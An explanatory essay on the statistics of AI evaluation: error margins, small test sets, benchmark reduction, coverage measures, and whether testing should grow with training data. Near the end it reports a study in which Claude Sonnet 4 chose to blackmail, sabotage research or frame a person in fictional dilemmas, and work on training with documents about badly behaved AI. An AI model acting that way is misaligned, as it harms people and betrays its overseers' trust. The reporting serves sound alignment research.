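A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) includes this variation when the model answers each question once. Averaging the scores from repeated runs reduces this part of the error but not the part that comes from the choice of questions.

Miller works out an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100 per cent. The differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of a result, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. If the model answers every question K times, and the evaluator averages the results, the variance of the score is

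(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n

In this example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, which is the reduction from tripling the number of questions. Repeats can still be good value for agent tasks. Nick Heiner estimated that a good coding task costs $15,000 to write, while running an existing one on SWE-bench Verified Mini costs at most about $32.

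The value of repeating questions depends on the test. NIST compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. One has questions about simple tables of data, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run than on the logic questions, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore gain more by repeating questions on the logic task and by adding new ones on the table task.

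For a multiple-choice question that the model answers in a single token, an evaluator can eliminate the randomness by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 60 per cent chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 40 per cent chance always gets it wrong. This changes what the test measures and can increase the variation between questions.

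Adding test items does not average out the effects of other choices in the test procedure. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, using two procedures that differed in how they presented the answer options and how they calculated and combined the scores. The two procedures produced largely opposite rankings, and the collection that came first under one came last under the other. More items would have made both rankings more precise without showing which one to use.

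### When the test set is small

The 95 per cent margin becomes unreliable on small test sets, especially when the score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a model passes all 30 tasks in a set, the estimated standard error is zero, which would mean that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticizes the use of this margin on small sets. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the factor of 1.96 for large n.

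They simulated thousands of test sets for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the calculated interval contained it. With 100 items, 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. This error is fairly small compared with the threefold increase for DROP, and it shrinks as the test set grows, but it can be serious with ten or twenty items. On a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals extended beyond 100 per cent and others had no width.

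Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements that are just as easy to calculate. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every value of p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the score. For a model that passes 30 tasks out of 30, this interval runs from 89 to 100 per cent. The second is a Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming at first that every accuracy is equally likely and updating those probabilities after each result.

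On DeepSeek's 30 internal coding tasks, a score of 67 per cent means 20 passes, with a Wilson interval from 49 to 81 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 21 tasks, with an interval from 52 to 83 per cent. These results are consistent with either model being much better than the other.

Uncertainty intervals are harder to correct when a test set is small and its items share sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups of related items gave reliable intervals at every size. Qiu tried a common alternative on SWE-bench Verified, estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole projects from the tested tasks. With 40 tasks from two projects, the 95 per cent intervals contained the target score only 53 per cent of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project cannot show how much projects differ. Widening the ordinary intervals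 with a correlation estimated from earlier systems' results raised the figure to about 94 per cent.

### Splitting a fixed supply of data

In the 1990s researchers looked for the best way to divide a set of examples between training and testing. In 1997 Isabelle Guyon derived a rule that the share set aside for validation should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters, so a model with 100 times as many parameters would need a tenth of the share. A larger model needs more examples for training but no more for measuring its accuracy.

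Guyon, Makhoul, Schwartz and Vapnik calculated test set size as a number of items instead of a share of the data in *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates?* (1998). For a program that misreads about 1 per cent of handwritten characters, they called for at least 10,000 independent characters, which would give 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate was no more than 1.25 times the measured one.

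More recently, McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, worked out the trade-off for models that predict a number, such as a price. Part of any such number is noise that no model can predict. If the noise is symmetric with a constant variance σ², and the researcher tests on m examples, the variance of the measured loss is

4σ² × B / m

where B is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. A larger m reduces this uncertainty, but it leaves fewer training examples and so increases the loss itself. McAlinn and Takanashi add the two together and choose the m that gives the smallest sum.

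The best split depends on the data and the model. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that anyone who uses an 80/20 split is implicitly assuming a particular level of noise. But in their formula, giving more weight to uncertainty has the same effect as assuming more noise, so an 80/20 split could equally reflect how much uncertainty the researcher is willing to accept.

A fixed ratio also becomes wasteful as a collection grows. One fifth of 10,000 examples is 2,000 test items, which give a margin of about 1.8 points at 80 per cent accuracy. One fifth of 10 million is 2 million items, which give a margin of 0.06 points, far more precision than most comparisons need. Setting aside 10,000 items instead would give a margin of 0.8 points and leave almost the whole collection for training.

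### Shrinking a benchmark

Evaluators often want to run only part of an existing benchmark to save money. A random sample of the items works, with a margin of error given by the standard error for that sample size. Methods such as tinyBenchmarks improve on random sampling by using earlier models' results on the full benchmark.

tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a simple version, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number s for how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones:

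probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

Researchers fit these numbers to the answers of earlier models and pick a small set of representative questions. A new model answers only those questions. Researchers estimate its ability from the answers, then use that estimate to predict its results on the remaining questions. The EvalEval Coalition reports in an article on Hugging Face that 100 questions were enough to estimate MMLU scores with an error of about 2 per cent.

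Most of the saving from cutting MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 comes from accepting a less precise score, not from removing redundant questions. At 80 per cent accuracy, 100 randomly chosen questions would give an average error of about 3.2 points, and about 250 would reduce it to 2 points. By this comparison, the 100 selected questions are worth about 250 random ones.

Ranking models correctly takes less precision than measuring their scores, provided the scores are far enough apart. Perlitz and colleagues, whose work the Hugging Face article describes, cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. They then designed a procedure that tests every model with little computation and uses more only for the leading ones, where small differences matter.

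The reduction for agent tasks is much smaller, between 2-fold and 3.5-fold. It comes from keeping only tasks with past pass rates of 30 to 70 per cent, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents. Agent benchmarks have few tasks, and their results vary from run to run. Cutting SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks by a factor of 3.5 leaves 143, and a hundredfold cut would leave five.

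Predicting scores from a few items works worst for models that outperform all earlier ones, which are the models evaluators most want to measure. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). The methods worked well when the new model resembled earlier ones, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was better than all of them, and none then consistently beat the plain average over a random sample. Choosing questions at random and fitting a simple statistical model to the results did better than most of the specialized methods, so careful selection mattered less than its advocates had assumed. NAAIMES treats it as an open research question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

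## What it means for a test set to cover a system's abilities

Coverage is the share of a stated range of inputs, abilities or situations that a test set samples, so the same questions may cover all of one range and almost none of another. Different ways of measuring coverage can also give different results for the same test set. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects by a simple count, but models that do well in one subject nearly always do well in the others. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated from these correlations that the 14 subject scores provide about as much independent information as 1.1 scores.

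### Coverage, size, precision and representativeness

A test of 10,000 additions of two-digit numbers is 20 times as large as a test of 500 questions, ten from each of 50 academic fields. At 80 per cent accuracy, the addition test has a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, against 3.5 for the other test. It can also cover two-digit addition completely, because only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers exist. But if the stated range is the 50 fields, and arithmetic is one of them, the addition test covers only 2 per cent of that range, however many additions it includes.

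The 500 questions cover all 50 fields, but ten questions per field are too few to measure any field well. The margin of error for a single field is about 25 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 246 questions per field, or 12,300 in total.

A test set is representative if its items occur in the same proportions as in actual use. Suppose 90 per cent of the requests to a company's assistant concern passwords and the rest are split equally among nine other topics. A random sample of 100 requests is representative, but on average it will miss about three of the nine rarer topics. A test with ten requests on each topic covers all ten topics without being representative. If the assistant handles 98 per cent of password requests and 60 per cent of the others, it will score 64 per cent on this test but succeed on 94 per cent of users' requests. An evaluator can correct the score by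 weighting each topic by its share of requests, but this can't supply a result for a topic that has no questions in the test.

### The share of a list

The simplest way to measure coverage is to take a list, assign each test item to the entries it tests, and look for empty entries:

coverage = entries with at least one item / all entries on the list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) did this for the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The researchers took 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) from the code and had a language model assign 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to them. Seventeen of the 22 had at least one question, so coverage was 77 per cent. The five with no questions were evading human oversight, self-replication or self-modification, automated AI research, collusion with other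 AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

Counting an entry as covered if it has at least one question is a lenient standard. Coverage falls to 12 of 22 entries, or 55 per cent, if each needs at least 100 questions, and to 27 per cent if each needs 1,000. Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17 questions, and autonomy had five. Even these may be labelling mistakes, since a model that wrongly assigned one question in 10,000 to an entry would put about 19 there.

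The high question counts also overstate coverage. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Most were MMLU questions, which qualified because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Many of the 9,502 questions under "process multiple modalities" contained only text, such as a description of a diagram.

The empty entries show gaps only in these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

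Other researchers have measured coverage against lists of human work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to map 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. For large benchmarks, they mapped small batches of tasks until new batches added almost no coverage. For WebShop, a test of online shopping, this took 300 of the 12,251 tasks. Their published percentages appear to be shares of 23 job families and 41 work activities.

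| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Work activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

GDPval covers over five times as many job families as WebShop with less than a fiftieth of the tasks.

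In these percentages, a family with one task counts the same as a family with thousands. Most of the tasks involve computing and mathematics, a family that accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. By the researchers' estimate, 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, but only 1.4 per cent of the tasks they mapped involve management and 0.3 per cent involve law. They also warn that a task can belong to an occupation and still leave out most of what makes the real work difficult.

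Measured coverage depends heavily on the rule for assigning items to categories. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and finds that they cover 24, leaving out 17 physical and managerial ones. Wang and colleagues had found that less than a tenth as many benchmarks covered 35. Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since Wang and colleagues included some for social and physical tasks. They also let one task count towards several activities, and counted an activity even if the benchmark tested only its digital form. Neither mapping is strict. *Meta-Benchmarks* lists MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, among its 21 benchmarks for "Assisting and Caring for Others".

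A test set's coverage is usually lower when measured against a more detailed list. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 114 items for economists, so it covers economists on a list of occupations. But O\*NET gives ten relevant activities for economists, and the items cover two of them. For purchasing coordinators, 117 items cover one activity out of ten.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

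Sometimes nobody has a complete list, only a sample. A company may have 1,000 requests from users and want to know how often the next request will be of a type it has never seen. The probability of all the unseen types together is called the missing mass or unseen mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

unseen mass ≈ (number of types that appear exactly once) / (number of items in the sample)

If 60 types appear exactly once among the 1,000 requests, the estimate is 6 per cent. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

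To see why it works, let pᵢ be the probability of type i. The next request is of a new type i if it has that type and none of the previous n did, so the expected unseen mass is the sum over all types of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Type i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up gives the expected value of the estimate, the sum of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is close to 1 for rare types. On average, the estimate exactly equals the expected unseen mass for a sample with one item fewer. The actual unseen mass also tends to stay close to its expected value. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 10,000 items, the unseen mass has less than a 2 per cent chance of being two or more percentage points above that value.

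The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. If the company sorts the same 1,000 requests by broad topic, perhaps two topics will appear only once, giving an estimate of 0.2 per cent. If it treats each exact wording as a type, 950 might appear only once, giving an estimate of 95 per cent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings of two people into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor produced 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement produced 78. Each subdivision raised the share of recordings in types with few examples. When wearable data was divided still more finely, about 95 per cent of the probability fell in types with fewer than five examples. That figure therefore depends on how finely the data is divided as well as on any shortage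 of data.

The estimate also requires a random sample, which most benchmarks are not. If test writers deliberately choose 500 questions on 500 different topics, every topic appears once and the formula gives an unseen mass of 100 per cent. That figure reflects how the writers chose the questions, not how much they missed. Even for a random sample, a small unseen mass only means that new types will be rare, and these could still be the most dangerous ones.

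A related method estimates the number of unseen types rather than their total probability. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how many theorems a language model knows. They asked each model for 20 theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times, and checked the names against reference works. GPT-4o produced 702 genuine theorems, and they estimated that it would reach 1,189 with 100 times as many further requests. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, the totals were 974 and 2,410, so the share of the estimated total already seen fell from 59 to 40 per cent.

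Extrapolating that far is difficult. With n₁ types seen once, n₂ seen twice and so on, the unsmoothed estimate for t times as many further items is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

For t = 100, one more type seen twice would lower the estimate by 10,000. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that gives much less weight to the later terms but introduces some systematic error.

### Combinations of factors

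A system may handle long requests and misspelt requests but fail when a request is both. With 20 such yes-or-no factors, testing every combination would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests. Software engineers often use a covering array of strength t instead, which is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors.

Take three factors: a request can be long, it can be misspelt, and it can have a file attached. Four tests are enough for strength two:

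| Test | Long | Misspelt | File attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

For any two properties of a request, the tests include all four combinations of yes and no. But they would miss a failure that happens only when a request is long and misspelt and has no file attached.

For 20 factors, eight tests are enough to cover all 760 settings of pairs. Each factor is "yes" in a different group of four tests, always including test 1, and "no" in the other four. Any two factors are therefore both "yes" in test 1. Their groups are the same size but differ, so each factor is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Because the groups share test 1, they contain at most seven tests between them, so both factors are "no" in at least one test. There are 35 possible groups, so eight tests are enough for up to 35 factors.

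Testing pairs of inputs may be enough for some software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90 per cent of software failures. It also notes that tests covering every combination of a given number of inputs can miss a fault that involves more inputs than that.

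The abilities of models that answer questions about pictures seem harder to cover. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) damaged photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and altered the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested four small models on all 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26 to 29 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly under every change made alone. In one case the model correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was blurred or the question was altered, but answered "brown" when both changes occurred together.

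Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the answers to combined changes were wrong, but with 400 combinations per question, many questions had at least one wrong answer. Wan and Wang reran the failures and reproduced about 90 per cent of them, so random variation explains only a small part of the failures.

They then checked how many of the affected questions a shorter test would have found. Covering arrays of 25 tests, which included every pair of settings for the type and strength of each change, found 53 to 57 per cent. Testing the strongest changes first found 65 to 68 per cent with the same number of tests. An order based on where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. Covering every pair of settings was therefore less useful than knowing where similar models tend to fail.

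Covering arrays also need a fixed list of factors, each with a few settings. This makes them better suited to testing image damage than open-ended conversation, where the evaluator has to decide which of countless differences between requests matter.

### How many different things a set of benchmarks measures

If two benchmarks always rank models in the same way, the second adds little information about how those models differ. Researchers can use the correlations between benchmark scores to estimate how many independent measurements a set of benchmarks provides. For k benchmarks, they make a table of the correlation of each benchmark with every benchmark, including itself, and square all k² entries:

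effective dimensions = k² / (sum of the squared correlations)

Four uncorrelated benchmarks give 16/4 = 4 effective dimensions, four perfectly correlated ones give 16/16 = 1, and two unrelated pairs of duplicates give 16/8 = 2. Papers usually write this quantity, the participation ratio, as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between models lies along one of k uncorrelated directions.

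Adding benchmarks has limited effect if they all correlate with one another. Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair have 3.2 effective dimensions, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise this above 4.

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Jason Wang (2026) calculated the participation ratio for three leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on several benchmarks. He calculated it both for all the models in each sample and for the half with the highest average scores.

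| Leaderboard | Scores per model | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 (458 models) | 2.86 (229 models) |
| Extended version | 12 | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (148 models) |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (19 models) |

The results depend on which models are compared. Across all models, most of the variation is between weak and strong ones, which affects every benchmark. Selecting only the top half removes much of this variation. Selecting by average score also automatically lowers the correlations between benchmarks, because if two models have the same average, the one that is better at mathematics must be worse at something else. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks had 7.12 effective dimensions, more than any of the three leaderboards but still far below 31.

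*BenchScope*, written at about the same time, reaches a similar result. For the Open LLM Leaderboard's six scores across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found 1.7 effective dimensions, and Wang found 1.78. Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, had a correlation of 0.96, so together they count as 1.04 effective dimensions. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the total number of effective dimensions by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

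Sha and Zhao treat the participation ratio as an upper limit, since chance differences in pass-or-fail results inflate it. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had a ratio of 29, but only eight or nine dimensions could be distinguished from chance, and two or three reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. Variety of topic made little difference to the ratio, which was about 18 for a hundred tasks using one programming library and about 19 for a hundred using seven.

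Wang draws much stronger conclusions using geometry. He represents a model's abilities as a solid shape in a space with many dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width from one angle. Two different shapes can have the same width from every measured angle. In his main result, the possible difference between them shrinks in proportion to

m^(−1/(d − 1))

where m is the number of benchmarks and d the number of effective dimensions. Halving it takes four times as many benchmarks if d is 3 and 16 times as many if d is 5. He calculates that the hidden difference between models could be 26 to 385 times the score gap between the top two models on these leaderboards, and that more questions on the same benchmarks could not reduce it.

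The correlations do not establish this. The result assumes that the shapes are convex (without dents) and that scores rise smoothly and almost linearly with ability. Wang argues that dropping convexity would only make the possible difference larger. To support linearity, he shows that a few combinations of the benchmark scores predict each score well. But this does not directly test how scores relate to abilities, because nobody has a separate measure of the abilities. The calculated difference is also a worst case, so two real models may be much closer.

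In one experiment that uses no geometry, he split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92 per cent of the splits, different models came first in the two groups. This shows how much first place depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it is weak evidence of large hidden differences, because closely matched models can easily change places.

Models can have many separate abilities even when their scores have few effective dimensions. Chemistry and French law are different subjects, but scores on the two may rise together because developers train stronger models on more of everything. If a developer removed most of the chemistry from a model's training data, its chemistry score could fall without its law score falling. An evaluator who had dropped the chemistry questions because they were redundant for earlier models would not notice the change.

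### Choosing items by the neurons they activate

Another approach uses a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, as a stand-in for abilities. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) ran benchmark questions through one model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded which neurons contributed strongly to the answers. Their method then repeatedly picks the question that adds the most neurons not yet covered. They use the selected questions to test other models.

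When *EffiEval* selected 5 per cent of the questions, the rankings of 17 models agreed with those from the full benchmarks at an average Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.9 means that about 95 per cent of pairs kept their order. Random selection also did well. With 100 questions from MMLU, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.89 for *EffiEval*. The difference was larger on school mathematics, where random selection reached 0.87 and *EffiEval* reached 0.96.

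Activating many neurons seems to help little with finding failures, which is a different goal from preserving a ranking. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures of neuron coverage on language models, though not the one in *EffiEval*. The measures usually rose when a test set became more varied. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with harmless noise, so higher coverage mostly showed that the inputs were new.

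### Who draws up the list

Someone has to choose the entries on a list, the types in a sample, the factors in an array, or the benchmarks and models to correlate. Even counting active neurons requires choosing a model and an activity threshold. The formulas can't show whether those choices included everything important.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats coverage as a question of content validity, or whether a benchmark adequately represents the task it is meant to measure. It cites a distinction between describing a task in words, such as "language translation", and specifying it through examples, such as English texts with German translations. English to German is one of 9,900 possible directions of translation among 100 languages. Whether testing that direction covers "translation" depends on what the person making the claim meant by the word.

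Official lists also leave out abilities that fall outside their purpose. The European list has no entry for preparing a tax return. O\*NET covers occupations, so mapping tasks to it would never reveal that nobody had tested whether a system can evade human oversight.

Researchers narrow these lists further before using them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) began with O\*NET's 18,796 descriptions of tasks in 923 occupations. It kept a task only if a language model judged it possible on a computer, the occupation mainly used computers, and workers did the task more than once a month. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The frequency requirement would exclude yearly work, such as closing a company's annual accounts, however important it was. A benchmark with one item for each remaining task would cover all of the shorter list but only 11 per cent of the original.

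An evaluator could instead take the list from the model's training data, in which case it might grow with every new model.

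## Should testing grow in proportion to training data?

Testing should grow with the number of abilities and behaviours that someone needs to measure separately. That number tends to rise when developers add more varied training data, but no fixed ratio connects it to the number of training tokens. Proportional coverage, the requirement that testing grow in step with the amount or variety of training data, depends on a closer link between the two. The argument for it has four steps:

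1. More varied training data gives a model more distinct abilities and behaviours.
2. Performance on one of them does not reliably predict performance on another.
3. Each one therefore needs its own test items.
4. Testing must therefore grow with training.

The argument is weakest at step 3, because evaluators can often test a random sample of abilities instead of every one.

### Rare examples and new abilities

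*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a model may need even its rarest training examples. It treats a class of pictures, such as birds, as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species photographed in foliage. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. If the training set has only one example of a subpopulation, the other examples may not be enough to predict its label, so the model has to memorize it. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur, but the training data doesn't show which, so the best strategy is to memorize them all.

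In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17 per cent of new examples will therefore come from subpopulations absent from the training data. A guess among ten equally common classes is wrong nine times in ten, so the best possible error rate is about 15 per cent. If a model fails to fit training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, its error rate is about 7 percentage points higher.

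More data fills in some of the missing subpopulations. With the same frequencies, 50,000 examples include about 12,700 subpopulations, and 500,000 include about 41,000. This supports step 1, but the number of subpopulations grows only 3.2-fold when the data grows tenfold.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive a growth rate for language models. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, and that the k-th most useful piece helps with a share of the training examples proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a piece, the number of pieces it learns from D examples is proportional to

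D^(1/(α+1))

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimates an α of about 0.083 from how prediction improved with model size in the Pythia models. At that value, ten times as much data would give a model 10^(1/1.083) ≈ 8.4 times as many skills, which is close to proportional growth.

The evidence for separate pieces is clearest in an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues built from 500 subtasks of different frequencies. As the training set grew, small networks learned the subtasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest. In real language models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one, which suggests that each prediction draws on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the formula with another simple model of learning, in which the number of tasks learned is proportional to the number of training steps, but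 doesn't claim that this model fully describes real training either.

All these estimates assume that new data has the same mix of content as the old. Another trillion tokens of rewritten solutions to the same mathematics problems would add far fewer new skills than the formulas predict. Step 1 is therefore plausible when the data becomes more varied, but not when it only grows in volume.

### Combinations of skills

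A model can also combine skills, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. A set of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four. No training set could contain an example of every group of four in every context.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots can produce combinations of skills they have not seen. The test draws on 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. It picks k skills and one topic at random, then asks for a text on that topic that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks on 52 per cent of combinations of four skills and 29 per cent of combinations of six, counting the best of three attempts.

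Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these texts GPT-4 could have copied. In a stricter version of the test, which left out the most common skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent of combinations of five skills and a topic. In a large public collection of training text, each combination would appear at most 0.07 times on average. So even if GPT-4 had succeeded on every combination in the collection, over a third of its successes would have been on combinations absent from it. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently in text and that the collection resembles GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

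*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that understanding a piece of text takes a random group of skills, and that prediction improves with scale at the rate researchers have measured. Under these assumptions, competence at groups of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. In Yu and colleagues' rough version of the result, a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. With 1,000 skills, going from pairs to groups of four multiplies the number of combinations by about 83,000. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) connects this to Feldman's account. Once a model has memorized a rare example, it may be able to use what it learned in combinations absent from its training data.

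If every combination of skills counts as a separate ability, the number of abilities grows much faster than the training data, and tests that grew in proportion to the data would cover a shrinking share of them. But in Arora and Goyal's theory, a model becomes good at combinations by becoming good at the individual skills, which is a reason not to count each combination separately.

The *Skill-Mix* results show a weaker connection between performance on parts and on combinations. When GPT-4 had to combine two skills, it showed 96 per cent of the skills requested. If it had shown each skill independently at that rate, it would have shown all six skills in 78 per cent of six-skill combinations, but it did so in only 29 per cent. Performance on pairs would have been a poor predictor of performance on groups of six, so the larger groups needed their own test, which used only 100 random combinations.

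### Whether one score predicts another

Step 2 seems to conflict with the strong correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests that also found an average correlation of 0.73. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), scores on other benchmarks were enough to put pairs of recent systems in the right order 83 per cent of the time.

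Like effective dimensions, these figures depend partly on which models the researchers compared. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A correlation of 0.73 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

Much of the correlation between benchmarks seems to come from models' general strength. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests of common sense, whose scores correlate with performance on other tasks. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, although there were too few models to rule out a real connection. General strength also leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*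 predicted each system's accuracy from two general factors, calculated from its other scores. Adding a language model's guess about that system and benchmark reduced the squared error by 42 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. One is that a single underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the abilities are separate, a model with high scores on every popular benchmark could still be weak at something its developer neglected.

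Epoch AI found what it considers weak evidence for separate abilities. About half of the variation in scores followed a single pattern of general strength. A weaker second pattern distinguished Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were good at agent tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath scores show that the mathematical weakness did not last.

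Correlations between models cannot settle this question, and changing one model's training is a more direct test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. The model was tested on fictional dilemmas, and in 22 per cent of cases it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful choice. This reduced the rate of harmful choices only to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the score improved more than the ability it was supposed to measure, much as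 it does when a model is trained on near-copies of test questions.

A different training set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice rather than choosing an action for itself. With 3 million tokens, it matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. So good behaviour in one situation can carry over to a very different one. Whether a test score predicts behaviour elsewhere depends partly on the training data the developer used to raise the score.

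OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with another method, which trains a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems after pretraining and before post-training. The documents about badly behaved systems affected the model in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document used made little difference. Anthropic, however, found that similar documents improved Claude's behaviour and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

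Step 2 therefore holds in a limited form. Across models, scores on one test often predict scores on another, but developers cannot assume that a gain on one test will carry over to others, especially if they trained on material resembling that test.

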